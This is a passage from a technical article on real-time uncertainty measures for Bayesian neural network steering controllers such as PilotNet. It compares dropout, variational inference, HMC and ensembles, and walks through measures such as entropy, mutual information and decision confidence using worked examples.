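# Real-time pointwise uncertainty measures for Bayesian neural network driving controllers

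## Driving controllers with a distribution over their weights

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) driving controller turns camera images into steering commands using weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that follow a probability distribution instead of having one fixed value each. An ordinary network gives one command per image, while a BNN can give many, one for each set of weights drawn from its distribution. If those commands differ widely, the training data did not determine what to do on that image. A pointwise uncertainty measure turns the differences into a number for a single image, ideally while the car is moving. An engineer can set a threshold on that number beyond which the car slows down or hands control back to a person.

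### PilotNet and the end-to-end controller

Most software for autonomous cars has been a pipeline in which one component detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path. An end-to-end controller replaces the pipeline with a single network that maps sensor input directly to driving commands. Dean Pomerleau built an early one, ALVINN, at Carnegie Mellon University in 1989. Most Bayesian work has drawn on a modern example, PilotNet, first called DAVE-2. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues built it at the chip maker NVIDIA and described it in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016).

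PilotNet learned to steer by imitating human drivers, from about 72 hours of video recorded together with their steering. The NVIDIA group expressed steering as 1/r, the inverse of the turning radius, because r is infinite on a straight road while 1/r passes smoothly through zero. The network has about 250,000 weights, and training minimised the mean squared error between its output and the human command. Because people mostly stay in their lane, the recordings held few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the group added artificially shifted and rotated images, each with a steering label that would bring the car back within two seconds. On a typical drive in New Jersey, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, the network steered for about 98% of the time. It ran at 30 frames per second.

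PilotNet was trained without labels for road edges, but its first layers still picked out the outline of an unpaved track in one image. When given an image of a forest with no road, the same layers produced mostly noise. A network of this kind returns a steering value for any image, and the value alone doesn't show whether the input was the track or the forest. The Bayesian work is meant to address this problem.

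NVIDIA later changed PilotNet's output from a steering angle to a trajectory that a separate controller follows. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* that the same steering angle can lead to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the slope. Their best version drove about 500 km of highway between human takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions. The Bayesian versions of PilotNet kept the steering angle as their output.

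A network can predict the steering angle as a continuous value (regression), or it can divide the range of angles into bins and give each bin a probability (classification). Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, tried both, with 200 bins of a quarter of a degree for classification. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, used only classification, reasoning that it often does better than direct regression. With binning, however, the usual training loss penalises a miss by one bin as much as a miss by fifty.

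Choosing among steering bins also has an advantage, which an example from the 2019 paper illustrates. Suppose a car meets an obstacle in the middle of the road, and steering left and steering right are equally good. The command that minimises the expected squared error is the mean of the two, which points straight at the obstacle. A controller that picks the most probable bin will at least pick a side. In either case, a signal that the situation was ambiguous would be useful.

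### From one set of weights to many

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, w. Bayesian training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights before any data come in, often a normal distribution centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the training data D, shifting probability towards weights that make the recorded steering more likely. The result is the posterior, p(w|D), which *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) describes as capturing the set of plausible parameters given the data. A weight sample is one draw from the posterior. With its weights fixed at that draw, the BNN is an ordinary network and makes one prediction.

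Averaging the predictions over all weights gives the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the camera image and y is the steering command. The first factor under the integral is the prediction of a network with weights w, and the second is the plausibility of those weights. Neither the posterior nor the integral can be computed exactly for a network of useful size. In practice, one draws a limited number of weight samples from an approximate posterior, obtained by dropout, variational inference or another method. One then runs the image through the network once per sample and averages the predictions.

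Suppose there are two bins, left and right. Half of the weight samples give left a probability of 0.95, and the other half give it 0.05. Each network is confident, but the average probability of left is 0.5.

### Why one set of weights is overconfident

A regression controller with fixed weights outputs an angle without a measure of confidence. A classification controller outputs a probability for each bin using softmax, which exponentiates the network's score for each bin and divides by the sum of these exponentials. These probabilities are an unreliable measure of confidence because they can be high on images unlike anything in the training set.

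Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a strong version of this for ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made up of finitely many linear pieces. If almost any input is scaled up without limit, it eventually enters one piece and stays there. Every score then changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the highest score and the others keeps growing, and softmax exponentiates that gap. With two bins, a gap of 2 gives the leading bin a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it more than 0.9999. The probability tends to one as the input moves further from the data.

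The theorem assumes unbounded inputs, so, as Hein and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. The experimental evidence on images is mixed. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks. On new photographs of the same kind, the average probability of its top category was 0.95. On pictures of house numbers, where all ten answers are wrong, it was still 0.80. A threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. For a network trained on handwritten digits, average confidence fell to 0.49 on greyscale photographs, and a threshold set the same way rejected nearly all of them. How overconfident softmax is on unfamiliar images therefore depends on the pair of datasets, which is a problem for anyone who cannot list in advance what the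 camera will see.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, trace the problem to the single set of weights. For a network with two classes and a normal distribution over its weights, they approximate the averaged prediction by replacing the score f with

z = f / √(1 + πv/8)

where f is the score at the mean weights and v is the variance of the score across weight samples. Far from the data f grows in proportion to distance. But the square root of v grows in proportion to distance too, so z levels off and the confidence stays below one. A distribution over the last layer's weights alone is enough for this. That is convenient for driving, since the 2019 controllers of Michelmore and colleagues keep the early, image-processing layers fixed and draw their uncertainty from the final ones.

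The word "fixes" in the title overstates the result, because the confidence levels off at a value that depends on the spread of the weights and is not guaranteed to be low. The proof also covers only two classes, although Kristiadi and colleagues report good experimental results with more.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A controller's uncertainty can be epistemic or aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which weights are right, and more data can reduce it. In the standard driving example, which Michelmore and colleagues gave in 2018, a network trained only on highways receives an image of a dirt track. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind will not remove it. For example, glare may have washed out the lane markings in an over-exposed image.

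NVIDIA had a problem similar to the dirt track example at the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. The team tuned PilotNet on recordings from the demonstration course during an unusual rainy spell. The car drove worse when the sun came out, and it failed to stay in its lanes when the fencing and banners around the course changed. Retraining on site with the new lighting and objects fixed both problems. Failures that more data can fix are expected where epistemic uncertainty is high. However, PilotNet had only one set of weights, so the episode is not evidence that a BNN would have reported high uncertainty.

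In the toy case with two bins, the average of 0.5 came from networks that contradicted one another, so the uncertainty was epistemic. If every weight sample had given left a probability of 0.5, the average would have been the same, but the uncertainty would have been aleatoric. Separating the two therefore requires examining the individual samples. Kendall and Gal argue that detecting inputs unlike the training data requires epistemic uncertainty, because aleatoric uncertainty alone will miss them. They also observe that very large datasets explain away most epistemic uncertainty, so the main reason left to estimate it is to detect rare and unfamiliar images.

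Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both together, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, radar might detect what glare hides from a camera. Glare also causes epistemic uncertainty if the training set contains no examples of it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers for using the two terms to cover many different concepts. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that no exact split is possible. It cites a finding that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic estimates did. For a driving controller, it is safer to treat "epistemic" as describing what a measure is intended to detect, and to test by experiment whether it does.

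### From a proposal to driving controllers

Much of the case for Bayesian networks in cars comes from *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2017), by McAllister, Gal and colleagues. They began with a fatal 2016 crash in which a car's perception system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky and passed the error on to its motion planner. They proposed that each component pass on probabilities instead of hard decisions. In their hypothetical example, a Bayesian system at an intersection misreads an oncoming car's indicator but still allows for the chance that the car will turn. The paper presents an argument and a research agenda, but no driving experiment. It mainly concerns pipelines of separate components, which a single end-to-end network does not have, but its requirement that the final decision take uncertainty into account still applies to such a network.

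*Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control* (2018) applied the idea to a steering network, using more than seven hours of real driving data from a converted Toyota Prius. The network ran in real time on the car's computer. Its uncertainty rose on tight bends, which were also rarer in the data. The paper proposed blending the human's steering with the network's according to that uncertainty. Later in 2018, Michelmore and colleagues tested in a simulator whether uncertainty rises before a crash. The 2019 work, which appeared at the robotics conference ICRA in 2020, added statistical guarantees and used the uncertainty to slow or stop a simulated car.

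Learned driving controllers have become much more complex since PilotNet. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, still describes networks that map sensor input directly to low-level actions, but many newer designs add a language model that reasons about the scene. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tsla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, while Waymo holds that purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard. Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, according to *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a slower vision-language model, and a safety check on the output while the car drives. No deployed system is publicly known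 to use Bayesian weights, but one may exist, since companies publish only outlines of their networks.

### What a moving car demands

A driving controller's uncertainty must be computed in time to act on it. At 30 frames per second, the controller has about 33 milliseconds per image, and every weight sample requires another pass through at least part of the network. McAllister and colleagues noted that sampling was of limited use in real-time systems and called an efficient representation of epistemic uncertainty an open problem.

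The uncertainty estimate should also come with a guarantee on its sampling error. Twenty weight samples give a rough estimate of the value a million would give, and an engineer who sets a braking threshold needs to know how rough. The guarantee applies only to the network's own distribution over weights. More sampling cannot show whether that distribution matches the errors the car actually makes.

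An uncertainty measure should also remain reliable under distribution shift (roads or weather that differ from training) and sensor noise, because these are the conditions the warning is meant for.

Even a measure that met all three demands would not assess the safety of a whole drive, because it is pointwise and covers only one image at a time. Ten minutes of driving at 30 frames per second produces 18,000 images, and each command helps to determine what the camera records next. Small steering errors, none of them alarming on any single image, can add up until the car leaves its lane. Responding to the uncertainty also changes later images, since a car that brakes when uncertain follows a different course from one that carries on. Michelmore and colleagues therefore defined a separate quantity in 2019, probabilistic safety, which is the probability that the car stays within a safe set of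 states at every step up to a fixed time horizon. They estimate it by simulating many complete drives in advance, so it can inform the decision to put a controller on the road but cannot provide a warning about the current image during a drive.

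## How the distribution over weights is approximated

### Why there is no exact posterior

Written out in full, Bayes' rule for the posterior is

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The numerator is easy to compute for any one set of weights. One runs the network on the training images, works out how probable it makes the recorded steering, and multiplies by the prior. The difficulty lies in the denominator, the evidence:

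p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

This integral adds up the numerator over every possible set of weights. It has one dimension per weight, or about 250,000 for PilotNet, so even a grid with only two values per weight would have 2^250,000 points. Linear regression with Gaussian noise has a formula that avoids the grid, but a neural network has no such formula because its units are non-linear.

*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), an overview of the field, describes two ways around the problem. The first, optimisation, is to choose a simple family of distributions and tune it until it is close to the posterior. The second, sampling, is to generate sets of weights by a procedure that needs only ratios of the numerator, so the evidence cancels. Michelmore and colleagues used two optimisation methods, Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, and one sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo,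 in their 2019 driving controllers.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, it switches off a random selection of units at every step, and engineers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. Each pass through the network then uses a new random mask of zeros and ones:

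W = M · diag(z), where each z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise

Here M holds the trained weights of a layer and p is the dropout rate. A weight sample is M with one mask applied. The controller stores only M and the dropout rates, and generating a new mask takes a few random numbers, so the controller can draw independent samples for as long as time allows.

Dropout training is linked to Bayes' rule through its objective, which is the prediction error plus weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Gal and Ghahramani showed that minimising this sum approximately minimises the difference, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, between the distribution of the masked weights and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model closely related to a BNN. A network already trained with dropout therefore needs no retraining.

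The approximation is coarse. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) points out that a model with two weights has only four possible masks, so all the probability is on four points. Gal and Ghahramani had noted that their distribution has many peaks, as the posterior of a neural network does. But the masks produce those peaks regardless of the data, and training can only change M.

In 2018 Michelmore and colleagues set the rate by hand, at 0.05, and ran 128 masks per image. Finding a good rate this way means retraining the network for each candidate. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) made the rates trainable. The obstacle was that a unit is either on or off, which leaves no gradient with respect to p. Concrete dropout replaces the switch with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with p:

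z = sigmoid( [log(p/(1−p)) + log(u/(1−u))] / t )

In this formula, u is a random number between 0 and 1, and the sigmoid function maps its input to the same range. The unit's output is multiplied by 1 − z, and when the temperature t is low, nearly every z is close to 0 or 1. Training can now adjust each layer's dropout rate along with its weights. The learned rates performed about as well as the best fixed ones. In the 2019 controller, they were 0.1, 0.08 and 0.08 for the final three layers.

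A variant of dropout designed for images drops whole feature maps, the grids in which a convolutional layer records where a certain pattern appears in the image. Neighbouring cells of a map hold nearly the same information, so dropping isolated cells removes little. In *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, Amini and colleagues at MIT made one random draw per map to decide whether to drop it. They argued that the Bayesian interpretation still applies, because this is ordinary dropout with the draws tied together within each map. Their steering network kept each feature map with probability 0.9, and each unit in the later layers with probability 0.5.

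Training converged faster with spatial dropout than with ordinary dropout. The MIT group also compared the two by dividing the steering error by the predicted variance, which penalises large errors made with low uncertainty. The average was 1.74 for spatial dropout and 2.67 for ordinary dropout. However, a method can lower this score by inflating its variance on every image, so the comparison does not establish that uncertainty rose on the images where the steering error was large.

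### Mean-field variational inference

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution, independent of all the others, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training adjusts these to maximise the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

Here q is the approximate posterior. The first term is high when samples from q reproduce the recorded steering, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. The same quantity can be rearranged as

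ELBO = log p(D) − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w | D))

Since log p(D) does not depend on q, any change to q that raises the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior. Training never requires computing the evidence.

To draw a weight sample, the controller computes μ + σε for every weight, with a fresh standard normal ε each time. It can do this while driving, as it can with dropout. It must store both μ and σ for each weight, which takes twice the storage of an ordinary network.

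The independence assumption can make the approximation understate uncertainty. Suppose the training images tightly constrain the sum of two weights but barely constrain their difference, so that the posterior is a long, narrow ridge in which the two weights have equal variances and a correlation of −0.99. KL(q ‖ posterior) heavily penalises probability placed off the ridge, so the best pair of independent Gaussians is narrow enough to fit within the ridge's width. If the steering on a new image depends on the difference between the two weights, the approximation gives it a standard deviation ten times too small.

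### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes no assumption about the shape of the posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is −log[p(D | w) p(w)], so that plausible weights lie in the valleys. Each round has three steps:

1. Give the particle a push in a random direction.
2. Simulate its path in small steps, each of which requires the gradient of the height over the training set.
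3. Accept the end point with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), where H is the particle's total energy. Otherwise, stay at the old position and count it again.

The third step accepts or rejects each end point to correct for the error from simulating in steps of finite size. A perfect simulation would conserve energy, so every end point would be accepted. The method uses only differences in height, so the unknown evidence cancels. If the chain runs long enough, its positions follow the true posterior.

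Each weight sample is a complete set of weights, and the controller has to store every sample. It cannot generate more while driving, because continuing the chain requires the training data and many gradient computations. It can pick stored samples at random, but these are independent draws from the stored set, not from the posterior, which matters for the sampling bound.

HMC also takes an enormous amount of computation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 of Google's TPU chips for a 20-layer image classifier. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the full run of three chains took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Larger steps reduce the computation but are less accurate, and making them 50 times longer cut the average acceptance probability from 72% to 12.5%.

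The 2019 driving controller used 10 steps per sample, on a far smaller set of weights. The two step counts are not directly comparable, since the distance covered also depends on the step size. But a short path leaves successive samples similar, and HMC's guarantee of eventual correctness gives little assurance about a short chain. Using HMC is therefore not enough to make that controller's uncertainty the reference for the other two.

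### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, trained separately from different random starting weights. Each trained network is one sample, so the car must store all of them, and each additional sample requires training another network. Michelmore and colleagues did not test an ensemble, but they cite earlier work in which a radio-controlled car and a small drone predicted collisions using dropout together with bootstrapping, where each network trains on a different resampling of the data.

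| Method | One weight sample | Storage | Fresh independent samples while driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Trained weights with one random mask | One set of weights, plus the rates | Yes |
| Mean-field variational inference | One random draw per weight | Two numbers per weight | Yes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One position of the chain | A full set of weights per sample | No, only repeat picks from the stored set |
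| Deep ensemble | One trained network | A full set of weights per network | No |

For a network the size of PilotNet, dropout stores about 250,000 numbers and mean-field inference 500,000. A hundred HMC samples come to 25 million.

### Making only the last layers Bayesian

A network needs fewer computing resources if only part of it is Bayesian. In 2019 Michelmore and colleagues gave each weight in PilotNet's convolutional layers and first fully connected layer a single value. These layers convert each image into a list of features. Only the weights of the remaining layers, which compute steering from those features, are sampled.

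The three controllers differed in more than the inference method. The dropout controller applied dropout to three layers, while the mean-field and HMC controllers had distributions over the weights of four. Those two also took their features from the network trained with dropout. These choices may partly explain the differences in how the three drove.

The law of total variance shows what the design leaves out. For a network output f(x),

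Var[f(x)] = E[Var(f(x) | early weights)] + Var(E[f(x) | early weights])

The first term measures how much the output varies with the late-layer weights when the early weights are fixed. The second measures how much the average output would change if the early weights changed. Fixing the early weights sets the second term to zero, so the remaining term covers uncertainty about how to steer given the features the early layers compute, but not uncertainty about whether those are the right features.

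Two images with the same features therefore get the same uncertainty. If the fixed layers learned to detect little besides lane edges, and a fallen branch left their output almost unchanged, predictions from the sampled weights would vary about as little as on an empty road. The limit on confidence that Kristiadi and colleagues proved does not cover this case, because it applies only to images whose features are far from those of the training data. The 2018 controller and the MIT one applied dropout to convolutional layers too, so their features could also vary between samples, but they had to rerun most of the network for every sample.

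### Dropout and the amount of data

A posterior narrows as data accumulate. Ian Osband objected in 2016 that the spread from dropout need not narrow, and Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proved a simple version of this in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Dropout training minimises an average over the training examples. Copying every example a thousand times leaves that average unchanged, so training arrives at the same weights, and masks drawn at the same rate give the same spread. In Bayesian linear regression with a weak prior, a thousand copies would shrink the posterior standard deviation by a factor of about 32.

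Osband and colleagues themselves call the lemma somewhat contrived. It is less so for driving, where consecutive frames from a straight highway are nearly identical. But such frames add little information, and an exact posterior that counted each as a new observation would become too certain, so some insensitivity to repetition may be useful here. The more serious problem is that the size of the uncertainty depends on a rate that somebody chose, so a value such as 0.3 doesn't mean the same thing for every controller.

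The lemma keeps the strength of the weight decay constant, but in Gal and Ghahramani's derivation it must fall in inverse proportion to the number of training examples if the prior and the noise level stay the same. This answers the lemma as stated. However, dropout masks at a fixed rate still switch off the same share of units as the data grows, so nothing forces the spread towards zero.

Concrete dropout is the stronger reply, and discussions with Osband led to it, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The terms that favour a high dropout rate count for less as the dataset grows, so the rates can fall. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation in the limit, but note that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it is to exact inference. The objection therefore applies fully to the 2018 controller, whose dropout rate was set by hand, and less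 to the 2019 one.

### Overconfidence between clusters of data

If a controller has trained at noon and at night, its uncertainty ought to rise at dusk. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that in small networks the two cheap approximations can fail to show such a rise. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, and dropout on that layer but not on the inputs. The variance of its output is

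Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[w_i] · ReLU(a_i(x))² + Var[b]

where a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i, w_i its output weight and b a constant term. Each squared ReLU is flat and then curves upwards, so the sum is convex. Along a straight line between two inputs, a convex function never exceeds the larger of its two end values. If the uncertainty is low at both clusters of data, it must be low everywhere between them. For mean-field inference, Foong and colleagues proved a weaker bound that holds along certain lines. Neither limit depends on the prior or the training procedure. When they ran HMC on a small problem with two clusters, the uncertainty did rise in the middle, which points to the approximations as the cause.

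Foong and colleagues proved that this limit disappears with two or more hidden layers, where both approximations can represent any continuous pattern of variance. Training still did not find the correct pattern, and in deeper networks the two methods were often overconfident by a factor of ten between the clusters. Even when training started from weights with the correct pattern, maximising the ELBO removed it.

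They also tested the practical effect on ship propulsion data, with each method choosing 50 training points where its uncertainty was highest. Compared with choosing points at random, this cut the prediction error of a near-exact reference method from 0.12 to 0.04. With one hidden layer, it raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94 for mean-field inference and from 0.22 to 0.69 for dropout. With four hidden layers, it made almost no difference to either method.

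Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) take the opposite view in *Liberty or Depth*, arguing that depth makes up for the independence assumption because a deep mean-field network can produce much the same functions as a shallower one with correlated weights. They measured accuracy on large image benchmarks and distances between distributions over weights, while Foong and colleagues compared predictions with those of exact inference on problems with few inputs. A method can do well on Farquhar and colleagues' measures and still give predictions that differ greatly from those of exact inference.

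The second standard is more relevant to a driving controller, because the warning depends on how uncertainty varies from image to image. But camera images have thousands of dimensions, and a new image rarely lies directly between two familiar ones. The dusk example is plausible, but neither paper tests anything like it.

### Whether ensembles are Bayesian

Deep ensembles were introduced in 2017 as a non-Bayesian method, and many later papers repeated that description. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues against it. The posterior of a neural network has many separate regions of good weights. An ensemble includes weights from several of these regions, while a typical variational method describes one in detail, so the ensemble can come closer to the true Bayesian average. In *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian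 Methods*, Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023) put both kinds of method in one theory by treating training as a search over probability distributions.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) proves that an ensemble whose members all reach the best possible fit is an exact posterior under a prior learned from the data, an approach called empirical Bayes. If the prior may take any form, the one that makes the data most probable puts all its probability on the best-fitting networks. Since these networks all fit equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged, and the posterior is identical to the prior.

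The proof is sound, but it guarantees little about the size of the uncertainty. It holds for any distribution over the best-fitting networks, including one that puts all its probability on a single network and so has no disagreement. How much ensemble members differ on an unfamiliar road depends on their random starting points and the training procedure.

Osband and colleagues raised a related concern, that ensembles have no source of uncertainty apart from the data. They add a different fixed random network to each member. The members learn to compensate for these additions on the training data but remain free to differ elsewhere. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this method that also adds noise to the training targets matches exact Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) addresses the same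 problem by supplementing resampled data with artificial examples drawn from a prior. Resampling alone can only repeat what the dataset already contains, so the artificial examples are needed to keep the members different where there are no observations.

### A check against near-exact inference

Izmailov and colleagues trained the same classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs by several methods and measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of their long HMC runs. Agreement is the share of test images for which the method and HMC predict the same top category. Total variation is the average distance between their predicted probabilities, where 0 means identical.

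| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with HMC | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The supposedly non-Bayesian ensemble came closer to the Bayesian answer than mean-field inference did. The first row shows that the reference has limits. Its chains gave similar predictions on most images, but some individual weights never converged to a common distribution. A car is unlikely to run an ensemble of 50 members. The comparison did not include Monte Carlo dropout, the most common choice in the driving work.

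A method that approximates the posterior more closely can still give less reliable confidence. The ensemble and mean-field inference were both more confident than HMC on these photographs, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. On corrupted photographs, HMC was less accurate than both.

Izmailov and colleagues trained their networks without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) because randomly altered copies have no clear interpretation in the likelihood p(D | w). Driving controllers often depend on such copies, as PilotNet did. Michelmore and colleagues mirrored every image in 2018. Counting a mirrored image as a new observation narrows the posterior, even though the car drove that stretch of road only once.

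## Measures of uncertainty for a single camera image

Given one camera image, a regression network produces T steering angles from T weight samples, and a classification network produces T lists of bin probabilities. Each pointwise measure reduces these T outputs to a single number, and different measures lose different information. Michelmore and colleagues used four measures in 2018 and added a fifth, decision confidence, in 2019.

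### Five measures and their estimators

In the formulas below, f_t is the angle from weight sample t, p_t(c) is the probability that sample t gives to bin c, and p̄(c) is the average of p_t(c) over the T samples.

Predictive variance applies to regression:

Var = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t f_t² − ( (1/T) Σ_t f_t )²

The last two terms are the variance of the T angles. The constant 1/τ represents noise in the recorded steering. For a dropout network, τ depends on the dropout rate, the weight decay, the number of training images and a length scale that the engineer picks. The 2018 network had τ = 0.00328, which makes 1/τ about 305, while its mean squared steering error was about 0.012. This makes the total a useless estimate of the error, but it can still rank images by uncertainty because the constant is the same for all of them.

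The other four measures suit a classification network. For the variation ratio, each weight sample votes for its most probable bin:

variation ratio = 1 − (votes for the winning bin) / T

Predictive entropy measures how widely the averaged probabilities are spread:

H = −Σ_c p̄(c) log p̄(c)

The entropy is zero when one bin has all the probability. It is highest when all bins are equally probable, where it equals the logarithm of the number of bins. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

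Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

I = H − (1/T) Σ_t H_t, where H_t = −Σ_c p_t(c) log p_t(c)

The subtracted term measures the average uncertainty of the individual weight samples' predictions, so the remainder comes from disagreement between them. Mutual information also equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from p̄. It is zero if all samples give the same probabilities, however uncertain those predictions are.

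Decision confidence starts from the command u that the controller has chosen. Michelmore and colleagues defined it in 2019 as the probability, over weight samples, that the network's output lies within a tolerance ε of u. The estimate is a simple proportion:

η = (number of samples with |f_t − u| ≤ ε) / T

They defined decision confidence for regression and remarked that it extends trivially to classification, without explaining how. The most direct extension takes f_t to be the angle of sample t's most probable bin. If ε is smaller than the width of a bin and u is the bin with the most votes, decision confidence is exactly one minus the variation ratio. A larger ε also counts votes for neighbouring bins as agreement.

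The choice between these measures can be based on a loss function. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as the expected loss after choosing the best available action. Squared error gives the variance, and the logarithmic loss used to train classifiers gives the entropy. By the same reasoning, 1 − η is the expected loss when the loss is 1 for an output outside the tolerance and 0 otherwise. None of these losses measures the consequences of a driving error, which depend on what is beside the car, but a loss based on a tolerance in degrees comes closer than the logarithmic loss.

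### Two cases with the same entropy

Suppose again that there are only two bins, left and right. In case A, half of the weight samples give left and right the probabilities (0.95, 0.05), and the other half give (0.05, 0.95). In case B, every sample gives (0.501, 0.499). The controller chooses left in both cases, breaking a tie in case A.

The averaged probabilities are even or almost even in both cases, so the predictive entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. In case A each sample has an entropy of

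−0.95 log 0.95 − 0.05 log 0.05 = 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20

and the mutual information is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. In case B each sample has an entropy of 0.69, which leaves nothing.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average entropy of the samples | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Mutual information | 0.49 | 0 |
| Variation ratio | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decision confidence | 0.5 | 1 |

Decision confidence is 1 in case B, even though every sample gives left and right nearly equal probability, because the measure counts only each sample's top bin. All the samples slightly favor left, so they all count as agreeing. If half of them favored right by the same small margin, decision confidence would drop to 0.5, while entropy and mutual information would barely change. Averaging the probability of the bins near u, another possible extension to classification, would give about 0.5 in both cases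 and so could not distinguish them.

Entropy is high both when networks sampled from the posterior make different predictions for an image and when they all make the same uncertain prediction, so it can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Mutual information is high only when the predictions differ. An image can therefore have high entropy but low mutual information.

### An obstacle that can be passed on either side

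The obstacle in the middle of the road is case B in practice. Suppose that the training data contain many such images, and that human drivers steered 10 degrees left in half of them and 10 degrees right in the other half. A regression network that outputs the angle f has an expected squared error of

½(f + 10)² + ½(f − 10)² = f² + 100

For every weight sample that fits the data well, the minimum is at f = 0, which steers the car straight at the obstacle. More data reduce the spread between samples. Estimating one average from 1,000 such images leaves a standard deviation of about 10/√1000, or 0.3 degrees. With a tolerance of 2 degrees, decision confidence is practically 1. The variance between samples is close to zero, and the constant 1/τ is no higher than on an empty road. Both measures available to a regression network therefore indicate that the image is safe, even though the car is driving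 at the obstacle.

The obstacle example that Michelmore and colleagues introduced in 2019 applies squared error to the choice of command, after the network has produced a distribution with one peak on the left and one on the right. If half of the weight samples steer left, half steer right and the controller takes the mean, no sample lies near the chosen command, so decision confidence is 0 and the variance is large. This could happen if the training data contained no obstacles and the samples extrapolated differently. Squared error in training, by contrast, removes the two peaks before any measure can detect them.

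Mirroring the training images, as Michelmore and colleagues did in 2018, can create the same problem. If an obstacle stood in the centre of a symmetrical road and every human driver passed it on the left, the flipped copies would show nearly the same scene with the opposite command. The simulated track in that study did not test this, but mirroring and squared error are both common. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), for example, still trains its controller's steering output with squared error.

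A regression network that also predicts a noise variance for each image would be a better warning system. At the obstacle, it could learn a variance of 100 square degrees, but it would still command the car to drive straight ahead.

### Outputs that can represent two options

A network avoids the averaged command if its output distribution can have more than one peak. The simplest way to allow this is to divide the steering range into bins. Each weight sample can then give half of its probability to a bin on the left and half to one on the right, and the controller picks one of them. In this case, predictive entropy is high, mutual information is close to zero, and decision confidence depends on which bin has slightly more probability in each sample. The controller must also keep to its choice. If the favored bin changes from one image to the next, a controller without memory could alternate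 between left and right and end up going straight on.

A mixture density network keeps steering continuous. Its output is a weighted sum of several Gaussians:

p(y | x, w) = Σ_k π_k N(y; μ_k, σ_k²)

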